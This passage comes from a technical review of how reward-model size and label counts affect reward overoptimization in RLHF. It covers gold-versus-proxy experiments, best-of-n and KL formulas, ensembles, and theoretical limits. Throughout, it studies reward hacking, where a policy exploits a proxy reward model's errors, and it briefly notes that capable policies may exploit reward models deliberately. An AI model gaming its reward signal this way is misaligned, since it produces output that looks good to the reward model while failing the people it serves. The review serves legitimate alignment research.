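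The 7-billion-parameter results are another reason for caution about the sources. On the five objective tests from the PPE benchmark, that model averaged 64.4% with 7,000 comparisons and 64.2% with 100,000. The larger set brought no improvement, presumably because its labels were different.

### Separating size from the extra stage

Wang and colleagues trained both model sizes with and without the forum stage, so their results separate the effect of size from that of the forum stage within each dataset. The accuracies below are averages over the same five objective tests.

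| | About 7,000 labels | About 100,000 labels | About 800,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, no forum stage | 64.4 | 64.2 | 68.3 |
| 7 billion, forum stage | 65.2 | 65.4 | 69.4 |
| 72 billion, no forum stage | 65.5 | 68.0 | 73.5 |
| 72 billion, forum stage | 70.8 | 71.6 | 74.8 |

Without the forum stage, the larger model was 1.1 points better with 7,000 labels, 3.8 points better with 100,000 and 5.2 points better with 800,000. On these tests, size helped least when labels were scarcest, the opposite of what we would expect from the claim about labels. With the forum stage, the larger model was 5.4 to 6.2 points better at every label count.

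The extra preference training added about one point to the small model, regardless of the number of labels. It added 5.3 points to the large model with 7,000 labels, 3.6 with 100,000 and 1.3 with 800,000. The large model also did better with the extra training and 7,000 labels than with 100,000 labels alone. Combining a larger model with forum data therefore reduced the number of expensive human labels needed, while a larger model alone reduced it only slightly. The reduction applies only to the expensive labels, since the extra training used 15 million forum comparisons.

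These averages come from only five tests and have no error ranges. The 7,000 comparisons, all from one dataset, may also be an unusually poor guide to what a large model can learn from few labels. Still, the interaction between model size and the extra preference training agrees with what Askell and colleagues found four years earlier on different tasks.

The pattern is weaker for ordinary human preferences. Without the forum stage, the larger model was 1.4 to 2.0 points more accurate than the smaller one on user votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. That is about half a point per doubling of size, close to Bai and colleagues' slope for helpfulness. The forum stage added 0.6 to 1.9 points. Part of its larger gains elsewhere came from making the models rely less on style. On OffsetBias, a test made of polished but wrong answers, the stage raised the small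 model's accuracy by 18.6 points after fine-tuning on HelpSteer2, but by only 7.7 points with style control.

Wang and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter policy against each of two 72-billion-parameter reward models, only one of which had been through the forum stage. With that reward model, the policy scored 64.5 on their in-house coding test and 78.1 on creative writing, compared with 56.6 and 73.5 with the other. They used no smaller reward model, so these results support the forum stage but don't show whether size matters. Some of the stage's largest gains are in mathematics and code, where a reward model is easiest to replace because, as they pointed out, developers can now check much of this work by rule.

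### Learning to tell policies apart

Forum votes depend on the voters' tastes. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the votes with a task that requires no judgment of quality. Its method, POLAR, trains a model to recognize whether two answers came from the same policy.

For each training example, one language model writes two continuations of a passage and a different model writes one. The reward model sees one of the first two as a reference and must score the other higher than the different model's continuation. The loss is the usual comparison loss, with the continuation from the same model as the reference treated as the preferred answer. The continuations came from 184 models and training checkpoints, which varied widely in knowledge, style and reliability.

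After the extra preference training, Dou and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model on 150,000 prompts, each with three answers ranked by human annotators. The best answer serves as the reference, and the model is trained to score the second-best above the worst. When the reward model is later used to train a policy, the reference answer for each prompt comes from a strong language model.

In one example from the POLAR paper, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference gives the correct answer, three. The 7-billion-parameter POLAR model scored a reworded correct answer at −1.3, and a copy of the reference with the number changed to two at −9.5. The score therefore measures more than shared wording. But a correct answer that first spelled out the letters got only −6.5, so answering in a different manner from the reference also lowers the score a good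 deal.

Dou and colleagues trained five models from 50 million to 1 billion parameters to see how performance on the pretraining task depends on size. The loss on unseen examples followed

L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425),

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the size lowers the loss by about 3%, and going from the smallest of the five to the largest lowers it by 12%. The fit is very close, but it describes how well a model tells policies apart, which is not the same as how well it predicts human preferences or how few labels it needs. Askell and colleagues had already seen these come apart: their 52-billion-parameter model did worse on the forum comparisons than the trend in size predicted, yet it transferred better than the smaller models.

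### Equal on preference tests, unequal as teachers

The finished POLAR models have 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, both outside the range of the fit. They performed about equally well on tests of human preference. Dou and colleagues then used each to train four policies by reinforcement learning and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Trained with the 1.8-billion POLAR model | Trained with the 7-billion POLAR model |
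|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3, 8 billion | 56.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 47.36 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 54.95 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 64.49 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

The larger reward model produced the better policy in all four comparisons, though by little more than half a point in two of them. In the other two, most of the difference came from five open-ended tests. On AlpacaEval, for instance, the Llama policy scored 50.2 after training with the small reward model and 72.3 with the large one. This advantage did not show up in preference tests, so a study that measures only accuracy can miss a benefit of size.

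The larger reward model gave a better training signal, but its parameter count may not be the only reason. It had 3.6 trillion tokens of POLAR pretraining, compared with 0.94 trillion for the smaller model, and its run used nearly nine times as much processor time.

Dou and colleagues also trained reward models without the extra stage, and some of these also lacked reference answers. All the reward models used the same labelled examples and trained the InternLM3 policy.

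| Reward model | 1.8 billion | 7 billion | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no reference answers | 57.60 | 59.73 | 2.13 |
| With reference answers | 59.45 | 60.76 | 1.31 |
| With reference answers and POLAR pretraining | 62.60 | 63.18 | 0.58 |

POLAR pretraining added 3.2 points for the small reward model and 2.4 for the large one, so it narrowed the gap between them, whereas the forum stage in *WorldPM* widened it. The small model with the extra stage trained a better policy than the large model without it. One possible reason for the difference from *WorldPM* is the amount of data. The 15 million forum pairs come to about 30 billion tokens, and even the smaller POLAR model trained on about 30 times as many. Recognizing a policy may also be easier for a small model to learn than recognizing a correct answer. But the comparison covers only one policy, one of the two for which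 reward model size mattered least, and the outcome could well have been different with the Llama policy.

The reference answers complicate comparisons with other reward models because they bring in knowledge from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and other strong models. They do not account for the whole improvement, since fine-tuning the InternLM3 policy directly on the same references left its score unchanged at 56.44. Human labels were also still necessary. After pretraining alone, the 1.8-billion-parameter model averaged 66.3% on a preference test, and fine-tuning on them raised this to 74.0%.

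### Comparisons from plain web text

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained a reward model without human labels. They split passages of mathematical web text in two and trained the model to score the true continuation of each opening above the continuations of other passages in the same batch. Each batch had 32 passages, so each true continuation was compared with 31 false ones. The 11 million tokens of training text made about 7,000 passages, which gave over 200,000 comparisons.

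The reward models improved more when the false continuations were harder to reject. When Fan and colleagues allowed cuts in the middle of a sentence, a batch often held neighbouring pieces of the same document, and the average score on RewardBench 2 rose by up to 7.7 points over the untrained starting point. When they cut only between sentences, the pieces came from less closely related passages and the score rose by 0.8 points.

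Larger base models finished with higher scores. Two Llama models scored 33.2 with 1 billion parameters and 36.2 with 3 billion, and two Qwen2.5 models scored 46.2 with 3 billion and 57.0 with 7 billion. But the ten-point difference between the two 3-billion-parameter models is nearly as large as the difference between the two Qwen models. The Qwen models had also already been tuned to follow instructions and started from higher scores, and the largest trained with batches of 8 passages instead of 32. These scores therefore don't measure how much a larger model gains from the web text itself.

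Fan and colleagues trained policies with their 7-billion-parameter reward model and, as a control, with the same network given a randomly initialized head and no reward training. On the MATH benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy improved from 26.8% to 42.0% with the trained reward model and to 39.9% with the untrained one. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on what the reward model had learned from the web text. Across two policies and two benchmarks, reward training added between 0.7 and 2.1 points. Researchers who compare a policy only with its own starting point could easily credit the reward model with all of the gain.

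They also saw an early form of overoptimization. Their standard loss includes a penalty that keeps scores close to zero. Without it, the accuracy of best-of-n selection on school mathematics peaked at a small n, then fell as n grew until it was worse than picking an answer at random.

Users' reactions in ordinary conversations with a chatbot are another source of free labels. *WildReward* (2026) describes reward models trained on such reactions, without annotated pairs. The 8-billion-parameter version consistently beat the 4-billion-parameter one, but the researchers lacked the computing power to try larger models.

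### A frozen base model

In all these experiments, training changes the whole network, which makes it hard to tell which abilities the base model already had. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, avoided this problem by leaving the base model unchanged. They took Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, which handle both images and text, and trained only a linear head on one of the inner layers. The smallest head had 2,048 weights. They trained each head to score a caption from the web above a copy with an error, such as a blue fence where the picture shows a red one. They used human preference labels only to choose the layer.

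Larger base models gave more accurate reward models on all three benchmarks. The head can only weight existing features, so this improvement must come from pretraining. This is the most direct support so far for the idea that larger base models have better features for learning from comparisons. The result does not measure how many labels a larger model saves, because Li and colleagues could easily produce as many errors of this kind as they wanted.

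Even with better features, what the head rewarded depended on its training data. Li and colleagues split a set of altered captions by whether another vision model could detect the alteration, then trained one head on each half. The two heads were about equally accurate on a general benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations, or descriptions of things absent from the picture. They trained another head with captions written by people as the better answers and captions written by the policy as the worse ones. It scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%, apparently because it had learned to recognize the author, length and style. Askell and colleagues had found that Reddit comments paired with a model's imitations made better pretraining data than pairs of human comments, but they suspected this was because their tests also contained model-written text.

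The most useful head learned from the policy's own mistakes, which automatic checks had identified. It reduced a standard measure of hallucination in captions by 5.1 points, but it scored lower on the reward benchmarks than the head it replaced.

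## Experiments with a large reward model in place of human judges

Measuring overoptimization takes far more judgements than measuring held-out accuracy. An accuracy test needs only one fixed set of comparisons, but a policy's answers change during optimization, so judges have to assess new ones at every stage. Each stage needs many judgements because the quality differences between neighbouring stages are small, and a study of model size has to repeat the measurements at every stage for each reward model.

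Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the human judges with a reward model, which they called the gold reward model. It had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system. They treated its scores as the true quality of each answer, so assessing another thousand answers took only computing time. The reward models under test, called proxies, had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and learned from comparisons that the gold model had labelled.

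### Labels and scores from the gold model

A policy with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written answers, generated pairs of answers to a broad range of prompts. The gold model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one was always labeled better. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which 90,000 were used for training and 10,000 were held out. The gold model, the proxies and the policy all came from the GPT-3 family. Gao and colleagues also trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, but left them out because their accuracy was close to chance and they did not fit the trend.

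They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

Scores from different reward models can't be compared directly, because the comparison loss doesn't fix a zero point. Gao and colleagues subtracted the average score of the initial policy's answers from each model's scores, so that every curve starts at zero. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above the initial policy's average. The proxies' score differences were on the wrong scale because each label recorded only which answer won, not by how much. The researchers rescaled the proxy scores to match the win probabilities implied by the gold scores. None of these adjustments changes which answer best-of-n selects.

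One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, a 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. With a hundred draws, it chose a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. On a single question, the gold score jumps up and down as the number of draws grows, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions.

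### Two formulas for the gold score

Gao and colleagues measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. They found that the gold score R followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, with different values for the two methods. In both formulas, α governs the initial rise and β governs how soon the rise slows and reverses.

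Even a perfect judge would produce a rise roughly proportional to d. Suppose the quality of a policy's answers is normally distributed with variance 1, and the selector can see quality directly. The best of 1,000 answers is then 3.24 standard deviations above average. Aouad and colleagues proved that, with normally distributed quality, no policy within a KL divergence of K can gain more than √(2K) standard deviations, which is about 1.41d, or 3.44 for 1,000 draws. An α of 1 would mean that early optimization achieves about 70% of the largest possible gain.

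Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trial and error. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the initial policy, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes the problem, but the new curves made substantially worse predictions at high KL divergences. Replacing the logarithm with a power of d requires an extra constant, and the best fits had such small powers that the curve barely changed.

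The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and its predictions then matched the gold scores when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. However, the formula depends on d, which rose only from 2.43 to 3.16 over that extension. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula to the low-divergence part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen the whole curves when they chose the formula.

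The proxy scores were harder to fit. They seemed to grow in proportion to d, but a straight line fitted them poorly, and the fitted curves underestimated them at high KL divergences. This limits the curves' practical use, because a developer outside the laboratory can observe only the proxy score.

### Where the gold score peaks

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

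d* = α/2β, where R* = α²/4β.

The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, a value that a caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum score. The score returns to its starting value at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

log d* = α/β − 1, where R* = βd*.

The coefficients below are invented to show how the peaks move when β falls. In every row, α is 1.

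| Method | β | KL divergence at the peak | Draws at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n | 0.15 | 11.1 | about 180,000 | 1.67 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 20.1 | | 1.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.35 | 41.0 | | 2.24 |

In the best-of-n rows, reducing β by a quarter raises the peak gold score by a third, but reaching the new peak takes about 130 times as many draws. Most of the gain is available with far fewer, since at 1,400 draws the proxy with the lower β gives a gold score of 1.56, compared with 1.25 for the other.

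The peak for reinforcement learning is more sensitive to β. Reducing β by an eighth doubles the KL divergence at the peak, because α/β determines the logarithm of d* rather than d* itself. A small error in β can therefore put the predicted peak far from the true one.

The best-of-n curve is very flat near its peak. With β at 0.20, increasing the number of draws from 1,400 to 60,000 lowers the gold score only from 1.25 to 1.16. A study with a small budget could easily miss such a small decline.

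### Larger proxies and later peaks

With the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons held fixed, larger proxies led to higher gold scores. For both methods, β fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. The best-of-n α also changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, α was so similar across sizes that Gao and colleagues could use one value for all the proxies and vary only β with size. Training on more comparisons also raised the gold score, although the coefficients changed less regularly.

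This is where the claim that larger reward models withstand more optimization comes from. For reinforcement learning, proxy size matters little at first because α is constant. At d = 1 the logarithm is zero, so the formula gives the same gold score for every proxy. Beyond that point, the curves for small proxies bend down sooner. A larger reward model would therefore help a developer little in a very short training run but a lot in a long one.

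Because the trends were regular, the researchers could predict the peak gold score from the proxy reward model's size. Such predictions would be useful for planning if the trends also hold for judges other than their gold model.

### Selection on noise and failure outside the training data

Gao and colleagues linked the coefficients to the two kinds of error described earlier. They used the gap between the proxy score's slope and α to measure selection on noise. For example, if the proxy score rose by 1.5 for each unit of d and α were 1, a third of the apparent gain would come from noise.

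They attributed β mostly to failures outside the training distribution. On this reading, β falls because larger proxies score episodes outside that distribution better, even though all the proxies trained on the same comparisons.

The two effects are hard to separate. If informative answers tend to be long and the proxy learns to reward length, selecting for length raises the proxy score without making the answers more informative. Although this kind of error is systematic, the researchers expected it to look much like noise in their curves. A reader of a forum post about the paper doubted that the terms could be separated so neatly. The paper's first author, posting as leogao, replied that a simple form of noise can be isolated but that the rest is "a bit blurry".

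Normally distributed noise can't make the gold score fall, but heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are not very rare, can by itself make it rise and then fall. If one answer in ten thousand gets an enormous undeserved score, best-of-n mostly finds good answers with a few hundred draws, but with a million it almost always picks one of the overrated answers, whose quality is only average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that heavy-tailed error can erase the whole gain in this way even when it is independent of quality.

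They then checked whether real reward models have such tails. A 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, and so were a 1.4-billion-parameter model's scores for random text. The 7-billion model's scores for random text were harder to classify. The results favour Gao and colleagues' explanation for β, but the scores are only indirect evidence about the errors. A sharper test would be whether gold scores fall below their starting value. However heavy the tails, selecting for a high proxy score can make the average answer worse than the initial policy's only if the proxy's errors are related to quality.

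### Policy size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimizing each against a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy wrote better answers from the start and gained less from optimization. The gold scores of both policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, although a larger policy might be expected to exploit a proxy's weaknesses sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both. With only two policy sizes tested, this is weak evidence that policy size doesn't matter.

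Another experiment varied the KL penalty used in reinforcement learning. A stronger penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold score. It only made training settle at a lower KL divergence, so stopping early would have worked just as well.

The researchers warned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. In the forum discussion, leogao said the result had not appeared under some other settings but had appeared again in other environments. A reader pointed out that it can't hold for every proxy. If the proxy were nearly identical to the gold model, anything that raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence would raise the gold score too.

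### Repetitions with other models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main pattern with openly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion, and their policy had 1.4 billion. Larger proxies and more training data again led to higher gold scores. They described this as a qualitative reproduction and did not estimate how α and β depend on size.

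With clean labels, Gao and colleagues found it difficult to observe overoptimization under best-of-n, so they flipped 25% of the labels to make it visible. They could draw at most 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats. With the invented coefficients above (α = 1 and β = 0.20), the gold score at that point would be only 3% below its peak, so their difficulty is compatible with the formula. Human labelers often disagree, so the noisy labels are more realistic. The clean labels may therefore make proxies look more robust than they would be after training on human comparisons.

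Coste and colleagues also found evidence against using validation loss as a guide to robustness. They trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on the same data with different random seeds. The one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did. Because the differences in loss were small, this shows that proxies with nearly equal losses can behave differently under optimization, but it doesn't refute the conjecture that proxies of different sizes are equally robust when their losses are equal.

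Combining the same five proxies is an alternative to using a larger one. Scoring each answer by the lowest of their five scores eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n, with or without label noise. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single proxy on clean labels, and up to about 75% higher on noisy ones. Combining proxies still helped when each had 1.3 billion parameters, so a developer can use this method with larger reward models too. In the forum discussion, leogao had guessed that ten naively combined 10-million-parameter proxies would do a lot worse than one with 100 million. Coste and colleagues did not compare combined proxies with a single proxy of the same total size.

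*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits some methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. This supports the formula's shape but provides no evidence about the effect of reward model size.

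In 2026, Aouad and colleagues reused the original design with a 70-billion-parameter Llama gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their gold model was at least 17 times as large as any proxy, whereas the 2022 gold model was only twice as large as its biggest proxy. However, they designed the experiment to study the number of comparisons and fitted no law for how α and β change with size. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, also used a learned gold evaluator, but offered their scaling fits only as descriptions of their data. Larger proxies tended to help in these later experiments too, but the evidence that β falls logarithmically with size still comes from the 2022 results.

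### A prediction about retraining the proxy

Developers can also limit overoptimization by collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues derived a prediction for this case. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh proxy for each, and α and β stay the same throughout. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

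R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. This counteracts the losses associated with β but leaves the losses from noise unchanged. Each additional round adds less than the one before. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds 0.29βd.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats. Later rounds avoided the collapse, but some overoptimization remained in every variant, and most variants gained little after three rounds. Proxies with 160 million parameters consistently did better than those with 70 million.

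The diminishing gains match the prediction, but the experiment doesn't really test it. The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous one, whereas the most reliable variant restarted from the initial policy in every round and trained each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far. When Wolf and colleagues did continue from the latest policy, it overoptimized in the second round and didn't recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. The assumption that every round is as productive as the first seems to fail once the policy has overoptimized.

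### Whether there has to be a single peak

Both formulas have one peak, which would make overoptimization easier to manage. A developer could increase n until quality starts to fall and then stop, without wondering whether it would rise again. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presented a theorem that seems to guarantee this. According to the theorem, the average of any bounded measure of true quality under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once as n increases.

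That statement is too broad. Suppose an answer is good only if its proxy score lies between the 80th and 95th percentiles or between the 99.9th and 99.999th. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer then rises from 15% with one draw to 50% with 10, falls to 26% with 300, and rises again to 90% with 10,000. The curve is guaranteed to change direction at most once if average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases, as when longer answers improve up to a certain length and then get worse.

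The single peaks that Gao and colleagues observed are therefore a finding about their models rather than a mathematical necessity. Their best-of-n formula must also fail eventually if quality has a lower limit, because the predicted quality falls without bound.

### How far the size trend can extend

A coefficient that falls linearly with the logarithm of model size reaches zero at some finite size. If β were 0.20 for one proxy and fell by 0.05 with every tenfold increase in parameters, it would reach zero at 10,000 times the original size. With α at 1, a proxy 1,000 times the original size would have its best-of-n peak at 100 nats, which would take about 10⁴⁴ draws to reach. Beyond the zero point, under the formula, no amount of optimization would cause a decline. The linear trend must therefore either bend at some size or stop describing anything a developer could measure.

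In this design, β can also approach zero because the proxy copies the gold model's mistakes. The gold model is the only standard of quality, so a proxy that copied it exactly would show no overoptimization, even where the gold model was wrong. In the 2023 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. Their largest proxy had half the gold model's parameters and came from the same family. Part of the measured benefit of size may therefore come from larger proxies sharing more of the gold model's errors.

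One such error occurred on the riddle about holes and water. From 30,000 samples, the proxy selected an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the 0.48 it had given to "A sponge". Heavy optimization therefore raised the gold score, though most people would say it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

The same difficulty arose in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which compares training methods meant to resist overoptimization. The main proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs, which left enough disagreement for the choice of method to affect the results. With a larger proxy, agreement rose to 95.2% and the methods gave similar results. The larger proxy may have been safe to optimize, or it may have been too similar to the gold model for the test to reveal its faults.

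Using a stronger gold model for larger proxies creates another problem, because small and large proxies are then judged by different standards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter gold model in its summarization experiments with proxies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, but switched to GPT-4.1 Nano for proxies of 2.8 and 3 billion because the gold model had to be more capable than the proxy. A cleaner study of size would use one gold model far larger than every proxy and from a different family, as Aouad and colleagues did, and would estimate β for each proxy.

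Even with an ideal gold model, these experiments would not measure any gap between the labels and what people actually want. Applying the trend to several of the reward models in the studies above also requires extrapolation, because they have 7 to 72 billion parameters, more than either the proxies or the 2022 gold model.

The policies in the 2022 experiments were also too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They drifted towards answers that happened to score well, whereas a more capable policy might work out what the reward model scores highly and write answers to exploit it. Gao and colleagues expected that their scaling laws could break down for such policies and advised caution in extrapolating them. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a phase transition in which larger models move beyond isolated tricks. If this happens, a smooth curve fitted to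 weaker policies would not predict it.

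## Theory and tests of how much optimization a set of comparisons supports

The finding that larger proxies withstand more optimization came from proxies that were all trained on 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues also trained proxies at every combination of size and number of comparisons, which tests whether a larger proxy needs fewer comparisons. For reinforcement learning, they varied the number of comparisons only for a proxy with 12 million parameters.

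### A threshold that barely moved with size

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size had a loss close to chance, and optimizing against them gained little. Above that threshold, all of them improved, and larger proxies generally improved faster. But the larger proxies did not need substantially fewer comparisons to reach the threshold.

In this setup, a larger base model reduced the number of labels needed only once a developer had a few thousand of them. With 1,000 comparisons, moving from 3 million to 3 billion parameters would have helped very little. The *WorldPM* results are similar. Without the forum stage, a tenfold increase in model size improved accuracy much less with 7,000 labels than with 800,000.

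The threshold may not hold generally. In a footnote to the 2022 version, Gao and colleagues noted that the threshold did not change with model size, which contradicted some of their other internal findings and might be an artifact of the setup. The 2023 version keeps the warning about an artifact but omits the internal findings. With 500 comparisons per task, Askell and colleagues' larger models were already benefiting from preference pretraining.

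One possible cause of the threshold is too little training. The proxies trained on batches of 64, so 2,000 comparisons gave them about 31 updates. To test this, Gao and colleagues compared four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons with a single pass through 8,000.

| Training data | Updates | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, once | about 31 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four times | about 125 | 0.684 |
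| 8,000 comparisons, once | about 125 | 0.655 |

These losses are averages over proxy sizes, and random guessing would give a loss of 0.693. If a proxy were equally confident about every pair, and right as often as its confidence implied, the losses would correspond to accuracies of about 56%, 57% and 64%. Repeating the same comparisons lowered the loss by 0.002 and did not change the gold score, while adding new comparisons lowered the loss by 0.031. The proxies lacked information that more training on the same labels could not provide.

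### Does equal loss mean equal robustness?

Gao and colleagues conjectured that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to overoptimization. If so, a small proxy trained on many comparisons and a large one trained on few would be interchangeable once their losses match. This would be useful because a developer can measure validation loss before any optimization and without a gold model.

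Their evidence is a plot of validation loss against the gold score after best-of-n with 1,000 draws, for proxies that differ in both size and data. They called the support weak. The test covers only one method at 5.9 nats, where two proxies might have similar gold scores even if those scores diverge with more optimization. Increasing either size or data lowers the loss and raises the gold score, so the plot would show a downward trend even if the hypothesis were false. The hypothesis has to be judged by whether proxies of different sizes fall on the same curve. Most of the points are averages over several random seeds, which hides differences like those Coste and colleagues found between proxies with nearly equal losses.

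Later, indirect evidence on accuracy points against the hypothesis. Raychev and colleagues studied generative reward models, which write their verdict as text instead of scoring through a scalar head. Models that reasoned before answering did better on fixed tests than models that answered at once, but this advantage usually reversed when the researchers optimized a policy against the models. Some partly trained reward models also produced better policies than fully trained ones.

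Theory gives a reason to expect a limited version of the hypothesis. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a reward model's average error limits best-of-n. Let ε² be the mean squared difference between the reward model's score and true quality, over answers from the initial policy, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Best-of-n makes any particular answer at most n times as likely as it was under the initial policy, so the mean squared error over the selected answers is at most nε², and the average error is at most √n · ε. If ε is 0.01, the bound on the average error is 0.1 for 100 draws. For 10,000 draws the bound is 1, the whole length of the scale, so it guarantees nothing.

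Up to constant factors, their limit on the shortfall from a good comparison policy is

shortfall ≤ C log(1/ε)/n + √n · ε,

where C measures how rare that policy's answers are under the initial policy. More draws make it likelier that a good answer is among the candidates, which shrinks the part with C, but they also give the reward model's errors more influence. Huang and colleagues proved that the √n · ε part is unavoidable in the worst case.

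Two reward models with the same ε have the same guarantee, but they can behave very differently. Suppose one model's scores are off by 0.01 on every answer. Its top-scored answer is at most 0.02 worse than the best candidate, no matter how many candidates there are. A second model scores every answer correctly except one in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the top score. Both models have a mean squared error of 0.0001, but with 10,000 draws the second has a 63% chance of selecting a worthless answer. The hypothesis can therefore hold only if proxies of different sizes also distribute their errors similarly, which validation loss doesn't measure.

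The amount of optimization a reward model supports also depends on how the developer selects answers. With the ideal number of draws, the guarantee for best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues proposed a more cautious rule that picks at random among answers scoring above a threshold, favoring higher scores. Its guarantee shrinks in proportion to ε and doesn't get worse with more draws. When ε is 0.001, the two guarantees are 0.01 and 0.001 before constants. In a test on school mathematics, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as draws increased, while accuracy under the cautious rule did not fall.

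### A limit set by the number of comparisons

These results take the reward model's error as given. Aouad and colleagues instead asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support, whatever reward model a developer fits to them. In their simplified model, each prompt makes a random part of a large pool of answers admissible, and the policy must choose from that part.

| Symbol | Meaning |
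|---|---|
| μ, σ | mean and standard deviation of true quality, which is normally distributed and independent from one answer to another |
| p | probability that a given answer is admissible for a given prompt |
| M | number of comparisons, on pairs chosen without knowledge of quality |
| K | largest allowed KL divergence from the initial policy, in nats |
| Δ | gain, the optimized policy's average quality minus μ |

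The initial policy chooses without any information about quality, so its average is μ. The optimized policy knows all the comparisons. Its gain satisfies

Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two quantities in braces sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use all the information in the labels. If the logarithm is smaller, the policy has already used all of that information, and further optimization doesn't raise the limit.

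The proof for K rests on a general inequality. When a distribution changes, the new average of any quantity is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the old average of that quantity's exponential. Aouad and colleagues applied this to t times an answer's quality above the mean, where t is any positive number. For a normal distribution the logarithm comes to t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

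Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Intuitively, very good answers are so rare in a normal distribution that each further improvement takes a larger shift in probability than the last.

The proof for M starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM are admissible for a new prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so its expected quality is still μ. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best labelled, admissible answer or fall back on an unlabelled one, even if the comparisons reveal the exact quality of every labelled answer. The best of m normally distributed values is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Replacing m by 1 + 2pM, where the 1 stands for the fallback, gives the limit.

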